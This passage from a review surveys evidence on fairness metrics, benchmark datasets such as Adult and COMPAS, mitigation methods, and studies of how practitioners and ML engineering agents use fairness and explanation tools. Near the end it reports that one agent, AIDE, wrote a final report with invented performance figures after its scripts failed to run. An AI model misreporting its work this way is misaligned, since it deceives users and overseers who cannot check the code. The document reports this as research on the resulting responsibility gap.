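Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 defended models on this leaderboard average 87.49% on such images, 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar design and 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. The 7.6-point gap is approximate because no one had published an ordinary result for many of the designs, so Bunzel substituted a related network.

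The 73.71% figure covers only changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, not rotations, blurring or a sticker on a road sign. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing.

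## Re-analyses of fairness metrics, datasets and mitigation methods

Two correctly computed fairness metrics can give opposite results for the same model, even if the model makes no mistakes. No experiment can therefore settle a disagreement between them in the way that a stronger attack can prove a robustness score wrong.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfect predictor selects those 80 people. It satisfies equalized odds but has a selection-rate ratio of 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The employer can reach 0.8 by selecting ten unqualified people from the second group or by rejecting 13 qualified people from the first.

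| Selection | Selection rates | Ratio | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the qualified | 50%, 30% | 0.60 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 10 more from the second group | 50%, 40% | 0.80 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 14% |
| 13 fewer from the first group | 37%, 30% | 0.81 | 74%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

It is hard to object to the first row if "qualified" means holding a pilot's license. But if it means a good rating from managers who underrate the second group, some of the ten extra people may be qualified, and the perfect predictor only reproduces the managers' mistakes. The table's numbers are the same in both cases, so any argument for a metric has to rest on facts about the job and the records.

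### How a guideline became a metric

US employment law uses the term "disparate impact" for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not the employer intends it. Federal agencies generally treat a breach of the four-fifths rule as evidence of such an impact. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how computer scientists turned this guideline into a formula called "disparate impact":

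$$\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{minority})}{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{majority})}\le 0.8.$$

The formula omits several parts of the guideline. It turns what the guideline treats as evidence into a definition, and people apply it to any decision, although the guideline covers hiring and similar decisions. The formula also merges all minorities into one group and compares that group with the majority, whereas the guideline compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 30% of another minority of the same size. The combined rate for the two minorities is 45%, so the formula gives 0.9 and does not flag a disparity. Under the guideline, the ratio for the second minority is 30/60, or 0.5.

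The result also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.84, which passes, but the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's.

In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. According to Watkins and colleagues, a plaintiff has to choose a suitable comparison population, show a disparity with a statistical test and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, and it also matters whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and the two often disagree. If an employer selects five of ten people from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but a difference at least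 this large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, but the difference is seven standard errors.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022, and six of them suggested the 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called it a legal requirement. Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, including false positive rates. An AIF360 tutorial used the threshold on medical spending data, which is unrelated to hiring.

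Fairlearn was the exception because it left out the 80% threshold. Watkins and colleagues worry about improper legal claims because people had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times, but about 392,000 of those downloads were of Fairlearn. Leaving out the threshold didn't always stop people from using it, however. They found a data scientist who couldn't find a threshold in Fairlearn and took the 80% from AIF360.

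### The rule's official standing in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies apply. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability regardless of an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

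The EEOC plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. Its agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescinding the guidelines would change less than it might seem. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the 80% threshold was never binding law. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines. The disparate-impact provisions are in the Civil Rights Act, and Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they also apply to AI hiring tools. A selection-rate ratio can't show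 whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says is the question for any such device.

### An income threshold that few women reached

Even a well-chosen metric can mislead if the dataset is unusual. More than 300 fairness papers have used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census survey. AIF360 and Fairlearn both offer it as a standard example. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

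Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that that threshold was extreme. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and about 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A program that always answered "below $50,000" would therefore be right for roughly 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard model trained on Adult is right for 85%, 91.4% and 92.7% respectively. It appears to work best for the groups one would worry about, but it improves on the constant answer by only three or four points for them, compared with about nine points overall.

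Ding and colleagues needed the actual incomes to test other thresholds, but Adult leaves them out. They matched its columns one by one to the original survey files until they had a nearly identical dataset with exact incomes. They then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, training a new model at each threshold and applying three mitigation methods (procedures meant to make a model's decisions or errors more equal across groups).

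Both the measured unfairness and the accuracy lost by reducing it varied substantially with the income threshold. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. A paper that tested its method only on Adult could therefore have reported a small loss of accuracy when a different threshold would have produced a large one. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the error margins on true positive rates were too wide to compare methods usefully.

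Ding and colleagues built five replacement tasks from newer census data, on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. Each covers every US state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The effect of a mitigation method varied greatly from state to state, and a model trained in one state had unpredictable accuracy and fairness in another.

The new data have weaknesses too. The main income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, although 37% of the people in it earn more than that and other thresholds are available. On the task about moving house, logistic regression is right 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for always giving the more common answer, so any fairness score for it would be measured on a model that has learned almost nothing.

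### COMPAS and its missing ground truth

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The data soon became a standard benchmark for fairness methods.

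Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept people who reoffended regardless of how long their records were, while keeping people without a new offense only if their records covered two full years. Suppose 1,000 people have two full years of records and 400 of them reoffend. Another 1,000 were scored too recently to have two full years of records, and 200 of them have already reoffended. The correct two-year rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. ProPublica's procedure would add the 200 but not the other 800, which gives 600 out of 1,200, or 50%.

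This error inflates precision, the share of high-risk predictions that turn out to be right. It doesn't affect ProPublica's best-known comparison, which uses false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the extra cases don't change that group.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, raise a more basic problem. The data record arrests, not crimes, and police don't arrest everyone at the same rate. For example, 30 people might reoffend in each of two groups of 100, with police arresting 24 of them in one group and 12 in the other. A model that perfectly predicts arrests would satisfy equalized odds on the recorded data, but its true positive rates for actual offenses would be 80% and 40%. Reweighting the dataset can't fix this without knowledge of the unrecorded crimes.

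The data have other gaps. A court can observe a new arrest only if it releases the defendant, so people held in jail have no comparable outcome. The two-year follow-up includes arrests after the case had closed, although the score was meant to inform pretrial decisions. A judge may also ignore the score, so equal error rates in the software don't guarantee equal treatment in court.

Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic benchmark. They explain that researchers still use it because reviewers expect a comparison with earlier papers, and because authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, which favors any free dataset with demographic labels. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but reports COMPAS results anyway, because the method it improves on had used the dataset. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*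 (2025) still uses COMPAS as its real-world case study.

If such experiments are meant as purely technical comparisons, in which the meaning of the labels doesn't matter, simulated data would serve just as well, as Bao and colleagues suggest, and nobody would mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits COMPAS with drawing attention to fairness problems, which is separate from its value as a benchmark.

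### House prices in an ethics tutorial

Toolkit documentation can spread unsuitable data further, since beginners copy its examples. In *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* (2021), a developer of open-source fairness software describes three cases. FACET, a tool from the consulting firm BCG, promised "better and more ethical decisions". Its main tutorial predicted Boston house prices from a dataset with this variable:

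$$B=1000\,(Bk-0.63)^2,$$

where $Bk$ is the proportion of Black residents in a town. The tutorial drew many charts to explain the model but didn't mention that one of its inputs was race. The formula also makes the variable nearly impossible to interpret. A town where 26% of the residents are Black gets the same value as one where all of them are, so a chart of the variable's importance can't show whether the model links more Black residents to higher or lower prices.

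The documentation for CausalNex, from a subsidiary of the consulting firm McKinsey, used the same dataset and suggested that causal models could make the world fairer. A demonstration by the Dutch startup Scailable predicted salaries from the Adult dataset, with gender as an input. Some of the startup's team at first thought a small disclaimer was enough.

The developer reported each problem publicly. FACET's maintainers replaced the tutorial within a day, CausalNex's added descriptions of the data to their examples, and Scailable's updated their documentation. One person came across these three cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. More than any individual, the developer blames tutorial writers' habit of choosing well-known datasets so that they don't have to explain them.

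### The same method on ten splits

Mitigation methods change the training data (preprocessing), how the model learns (in-training) or the decisions of a finished model (postprocessing). Researchers usually tested their own method on their own version of a dataset, so the results were hard to compare.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran four mitigation methods and several ordinary classifiers on the same five datasets, including Adult and two versions of COMPAS. They split each dataset at random ten times, with two thirds for training and one third for testing. No method was both fairest and most accurate on all the datasets. A single method's fairness scores varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues called the methods more brittle than people had thought.

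Part of this variation must come from measurement, because each split changes the test set as well as the training data. Suppose a fixed model selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, a true ratio of 0.8. With 100 test people in each group, the measured ratio will lie between about 0.59 and 1.09 in 95% of samples, so the same model could pass the four-fifths threshold on one split and fail it on the next. One of the five datasets has only 118 people, which leaves about 39 for testing.

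Fairness scores can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. A researcher who trains one unfair model, applies a mitigation method and gets a fairer one may therefore be seeing only this variation.

Friedler and colleagues also found that data preparation affected the results. One method was consistently more accurate with a particular type of classifier when they recorded race as two categories instead of several. They recommend reporting results for more than one way of preparing the data and for several random splits.

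They also found that many fairness metrics rise and fall together across runs, and they advise against inventing more of them. Correlated metrics aren't necessarily interchangeable, though. The perfect predictor in the hiring example passes equalized odds but fails the four-fifths rule.

### Unprocessing

None of the four methods in that comparison was a postprocessing method. The simplest postprocessing method takes a model that scores each person and chooses a separate cutoff for each group so that the groups' error rates match. Researchers widely assumed that more sophisticated methods would do better, and hundreds of papers reported improvements over it.

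Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two mistakes had made postprocessing look worse than it is. The first is that researchers compared methods at different levels of fairness. They normally required postprocessing to equalize error rates exactly, partly because popular packages lacked an efficient way to allow a small gap, while competing methods usually left one. For example, if a new method reaches 78% accuracy with a gap of 0.05 and postprocessing reaches 76% with no gap, the new method had an easier problem to solve because it didn't have to equalize error rates exactly.

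The second mistake is comparing methods that start from different models. A fairness method built on a strong model may beat postprocessing applied to a weak one, even if the method itself contributes nothing.

Their remedy uses one operation in two directions. Let $R$ be a model's score for a person, $S$ the person's group and $t_S$ the cutoff for that group. Postprocessing at level $r$ solves

$$\min_{t}\;P\big(\mathbf 1[R\ge t_S]\ne Y\big)\quad\text{subject to an equalized odds gap of at most }r.$$

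The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates. Exact equality can require deciding some cases at random. Unprocessing solves the same problem without the limit on the gap, finding the cutoffs that make a model produced by a fairness method as accurate as possible. Suppose the 78% model reaches 79% after unprocessing and an ordinary model reaches 81%. The ordinary model has the better scores for this purpose, and postprocessing it to a gap of 0.05 gives a fair comparison with the original 78%.

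Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, four of which used no fairness method. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per experiment and 11,000 in total. They used the five census tasks from Ding and colleagues and a survey of medical spending. In each experiment, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and then postprocessed it to reach each fairness gap from zero upward in steps of 0.01. They made these choices on validation data and measured the results on a separate test set.

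In every experiment, this one model with adjusted cutoffs matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the 95% error margins. The accuracy margins are narrow because the test sets are large. The income task has about 320,000 people in its test set, so a model with 80% accuracy has a margin of roughly 0.14 percentage points. Learned fair representations, a preprocessing method from 2013 that had become a standard baseline, produced no model with both high accuracy and a small fairness gap.

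On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may benefit from using more computing time, since one of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. If so, the benefit is better scores, which postprocessing can also use.

Both researchers had a stake in the outcome. Hardt co-invented postprocessing for equalized odds, and Cruz helped create FairGBM, one of the methods that did not beat postprocessing. They have published their code and all their results, so others can check them.

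The result may not carry over to images or text, because all the data are tabular. Current methods probably come close to the best possible scores on such data, and in theory postprocessing should then be close to optimal. The size of a gap also depends on which groups the experimenter includes. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with only the two largest.

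Using separate cutoffs also requires knowing each person's group when making the decision. US law forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race on employment tests, so the method with the best measured results may not be available for the hiring decisions that the four-fifths rule covers. Cruz and Hardt make no claim about whether equal error rates are the right goal. They also left out two popular datasets. They excluded COMPAS because of its data problems, and German Credit because it has only 1,000 people and a person's sex can't be recovered from its coding. Friedler and colleagues had used German Credit to measure fairness between the sexes, so that part of their comparison has no clear meaning.

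### Word vectors that kept their gender

A mitigation method can also succeed on its metric and leave the problem in place. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are similar for words that people use in similar ways. They also absorb stereotypes from the text they learn from. Researchers measured the gender bias of a word $w$ by its projection on a "gender direction":

$$\text{bias}(w)=w\cdot(\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}).$$

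One debiasing method, Hard-Debiased, sets this projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. Another, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which the user can then drop.

An example with two coordinates shows what can go wrong. The first coordinate stands for gender and the second for something that goes with it in the training text, such as caring work. Suppose "nurse" is $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, "receptionist" is $(-0.5,\,0.7)$ and "captain" is $(0.6,\,-0.6)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all three words neutral according to the metric. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "captain", so anyone who knows the stereotype of one can guess that of the other.

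Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. Finally, they counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbors and correlated this count with the profession's original bias.

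| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. The debiasing therefore removed only a small part of the gender information that these tests can detect. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three standard association tests on each embedding, including one for whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. All six results were significant at the 5% level, and five would remain significant after correcting for six tests.

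Some of this clustering reflects ordinary meaning. The most biased words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "training camp" on the other, and any useful embedding will separate clothing from sports. The experiments show that gender is easy to recover from the vectors, but not that a system built on them discriminates. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly about a résumé classifier that learns to prefer men from indirect cues, but they didn't build one. A developer would have to test such a classifier's own decisions, because it might or might not discriminate even if every word in the vocabulary had a bias score of zero.

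## Studies of practitioners and AI agents using the tools

A user who knows the limits of an explanation or a fairness metric can work around them. Researchers have studied whether practitioners do this by giving them a tool, some data and a task, and watching them work.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met in their work. They then built those problems into a task using the Adult income data and recruited eleven practitioners to work on it. Five used SHAP plots of a complex model. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. A GAM needs no separate explanation method because a person can inspect the whole model by looking at its curves.

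Kaur and colleagues planted one of the errors in the age data. For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the real age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The plots then showed a spike in the model's predictions at age 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. Another said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

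Participants noticed the other planted data errors no more often. Three saw that two features both recorded education, three questioned some arbitrary categories for working hours, and one saw that three job categories were the same category under different names. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. They did better on two questions of judgment. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model.

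Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners, using the same data, models and plots, and asked what the axes of each plot represented. The table shows how well respondents described the importance score axis.

| What the plot explains | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | No understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
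| The whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Many people thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. The percentages probably cover only some of the 197 participants, since no whole number of people out of 197 comes to 1.9%. Describing an axis in words is harder than reading a value off it. On multiple-choice questions about the plots, more confident people did tend to be more accurate (correlation 0.49).

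In an experiment within the survey, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for 97 randomly chosen participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants found the explanations about as reasonable as the others did, and few in either group voiced suspicion. They had less confidence in the model, which is sensible because a strange plot may accurately show a bad model, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants rated its readiness above neutral.

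In the unaltered condition, the plots were probably not at fault, and most of the mistakes seem to have come from how people read them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking whether SHAP can be trusted on a dataset by training a GAM on it. If the GAM is as accurate as the complex model, interactions between features matter little, and a single score per feature leaves out little. SHAP passes this check in the 2020 study, where the GAM's accuracy was 0.907 and the complex model's was 0.904.

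Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) had reviewed LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP and argued that adopting such methods may be worse than not using them. The 2024 experiment supports this claim for one kind of task.

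### Confidence without comprehension

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared what people understood with how confident they felt. The researchers gave LIME explanations to 24 people with data science experience and SHAP explanations to 22 others. The model being explained sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the plots, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This isolates the skill of reading a plot, but it also stops people from using the background knowledge they would use at work.

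Participants studied three examples with explanations, then answered questions about how the features affected the model's decision on two new homes. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0. The average score was 13.7 for SHAP and 11.4 for LIME, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More confident SHAP users scored higher, but confidence did not predict scores among LIME users, whose median score was 10 for those with high confidence, 14 for average confidence and 11 for low confidence. These groups had only six to ten people each, so the contrast between the two tools is uncertain. Of the 20 people Jalali and colleagues asked, 15 found the second home easier than the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about it correctly.

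Some errors came from how SHAP draws its plots. The scale changed from one plot to the next, so a feature with a tiny effect could get a long bar if the other effects were tiny too. Participants who overlooked the scale thought the feature mattered a lot.

Two other studies suggest that people's errors aren't limited to misreading bars. According to *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw Shapley explanations wrongly believed they knew which changes would produce a different outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in general, people can't infer this from such attributions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the explicit content well in the explanations they found easiest, but poorly understood what those explanations left out.

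### Removing sex to make a model fair

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed eleven practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. The practitioners first built a model on their own to predict, from about 650 records, which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one and applied it while thinking aloud.

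Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", and none of the seven considered whether other features might stand in for them. Suppose 80 of 100 girls and 20 of 100 boys attend an evening class, and a model offers tutoring to everyone who doesn't attend. It offers tutoring to 20% of the girls and 80% of the boys, even though sex isn't an input. If the analyst has deleted the column for sex from the data altogether, Fairlearn and AIF360 can't reveal the gap, because they need data on each student's group.

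The toolkits also changed the problem some participants tried to solve. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits offered more support for it. This switch requires choosing a cutoff, and Ding and colleagues' results on income thresholds show how much that choice can change the measured unfairness.

Most participants copied their code directly from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature implied. Participants had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits, so the time limit may explain some of the copying. But in a separate online survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 respondents said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work.

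### What toolkits changed for 30 practitioners

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 30 practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023). Twenty had used Fairlearn or AIF360 before. All of the participants considered how to build a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The other ten then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a similar task about the use of medical services.

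Before the tutorial, the newcomers rarely thought about fairness unprompted. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs, compared metrics and suggested ways to reduce the differences. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits affected how people thought about other harms, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all, how the data collection affected patients' privacy, or how much energy the training used.

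Twelve of the 30 participants computed every available metric without asking what it meant, and accepted the model once some values, often arbitrary ones, looked good. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. Experience may help, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between the newcomers and the most experienced group about 8% of the time.

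The study had no group that did both tasks without a tutorial, so the newcomers' progress may be partly due to practice or the interviewers' questions. One participant said that the discussion as a whole, more than the toolkit, helped them notice harms they would have missed.

None of these studies can show how common misuse is in industry. Deng and colleagues' eleven participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, seven out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 89%. The bias could go either way. People who volunteer for a fairness study may be more careful than their colleagues, but a short exercise on unfamiliar data gives them less time and help than a real project would. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners at one company, remarks that little is known about how people adopt new interpretability techniques in production.

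### Agents that received a fairness instruction

Machine-learning engineering agents use a language model to write, run and revise training code in response to a plain-language request. Their developers advertise them to people with little technical knowledge. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on a request from an imaginary dermatologist for a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The training data had over 17,000 images with labels for skin tone.

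Richter and colleagues wrote four versions of the request, each more specific than the last, and ran each agent seven times per version. They then read the code to see what the agents had done.

| What the request said about fairness | AIDE runs that tried to improve fairness across skin tones | MLZero runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
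| Also: keep the performance gap between light and dark skin small | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Also: consider techniques such as reweighting the groups | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

When the request was only to be fair, AIDE's code didn't read the skin-tone column. MLZero used skin tone as an input to the model and weighted malignant and benign cases differently, a step unrelated to skin tone. Under the third request, two of MLZero's runs reported performance for each group but did nothing to improve it. The agents therefore addressed fairness most often when the user already knew which techniques to ask for.

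Following the instruction didn't make the models fairer. Richter and colleagues tested them on 656 separate images and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the models often scored close to that on the darkest skin, even when the agent had reweighted the groups. On average, the agents' models were less accurate and less fair than models experts had built by hand, and their AUC was at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists. With so few test images, any model would show some gap between groups by chance, so the low scores on dark skin are stronger evidence than the exact size of a gap.

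A bug in AIDE prevented many of its scripts from running, and in some runs no model worked. The agent still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues had to repair the software before continuing.

A dermatologist who can't read code would have little chance of noticing any of this. Someone has to read the code to see that it ignores skin tone, and test a reweighted model on new images with skin-tone labels to see that it still fails on dark skin. Richter and colleagues call this a responsibility gap, because the person who requested the model is supposed to oversee it but can't see the decisions that matter.

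The experiment covers one task and two agents. Both agents ran on language models from 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer agents may comply more often. Better compliance would close the responsibility gap only if the user could also check the result.

### What users gain from the tools

The same studies contain evidence in the tools' favor. The plots in the 2020 study displayed the planted error, and some people used them to find it. One survey participant asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds, even though the feature names in that person's plots had been scrambled.

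Fairness toolkits also seem to prompt people to start thinking about fairness. The newcomers in Delft began to consider unfairness only after they had seen a toolkit, and one said it showed that bias could enter in places other than the dataset. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 32 of 39 respondents said that learning the concepts and terms was a likely reason to explore a toolkit. Only five of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness, so a toolkit may be the only structure available to many of the others.

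A shared vocabulary helps people who don't write code take part. Some experienced users in the Delft study relied on the toolkits to explain the issue to business colleagues. Several participants in Deng and colleagues' study valued Fairlearn's charts for the same reason. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, found SHAP plots confusing. But one thought customers who didn't understand the plots could still use them to contest a decision, because they would know where to inquire further.

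*Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from the Delft project, concludes that toolkits bring structure and awareness but help people find only the harms they already had in mind. Its 29 interviews appear to overlap with those of Balayn and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

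Using a simpler model has the best support. In the 2020 survey, which assigned the tools at random, people using a GAM read the plots more accurately and reported less mental effort than people using SHAP, but they were no more reluctant to deploy the model.

Showing more informative examples also looks promising. Jalali and colleagues added explanations of homes that the model had misclassified and of similar homes in other price classes. Correct guesses about the model's prediction rose from 35 of 92 to 54 of 92. However, participants saw the same test homes and questions both times, so some of the gain may come from practice.

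*ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text to SHAP plots, and users strongly preferred the combination. In the evaluation, people rated how well they thought they understood the explanation. Since LIME users' confidence was unrelated to their scores, these ratings can't establish that the text improves understanding.

Documentation alone did not prevent the errors. Kaur and colleagues gave all participants a tutorial on their tool, and most still couldn't describe the plots. Deng and colleagues' participants went straight to the example code, so better examples might reach more people than better explanations, though no study here compared the two.

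Deng and colleagues recommend warnings that appear when a user is about to make a common mistake, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners don't always heed the existing warnings in Fairlearn. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) presents software that gives more specific warnings. It follows the data through an analyst's code and notifies the analyst during the work of protected groups, features that may stand in for them, missing values and differences in performance between groups. A notice about stand-in features would address the mistake that seven of Deng and colleagues' participants made.

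The argument for training relies on comparisons between people who chose different ways to learn about fairness. In the Delft study, the ten practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other fields all chose metrics to suit the case. Four others had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits, and none of them mentioned any harms in the interview. Practitioners may learn more from discussion than from software demonstrations, but those who seek out discussions may have been more thoughtful to begin with.

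Required checks are easy to perform badly. One participant in the Delft study warned that many companies already treat fairness as a box to tick, and Deng and colleagues didn't test the fairness checklists they suggest, which are modelled on those in medicine and aviation. A check that produces a measurement is harder to fake. Richter and colleagues' test on separate images revealed poor performance on dark skin even where the code contained a fairness step. That test requires images with skin-tone labels, which the melanoma task in MLE-bench, OpenAI's widely used benchmark for AI agents, does not provide.
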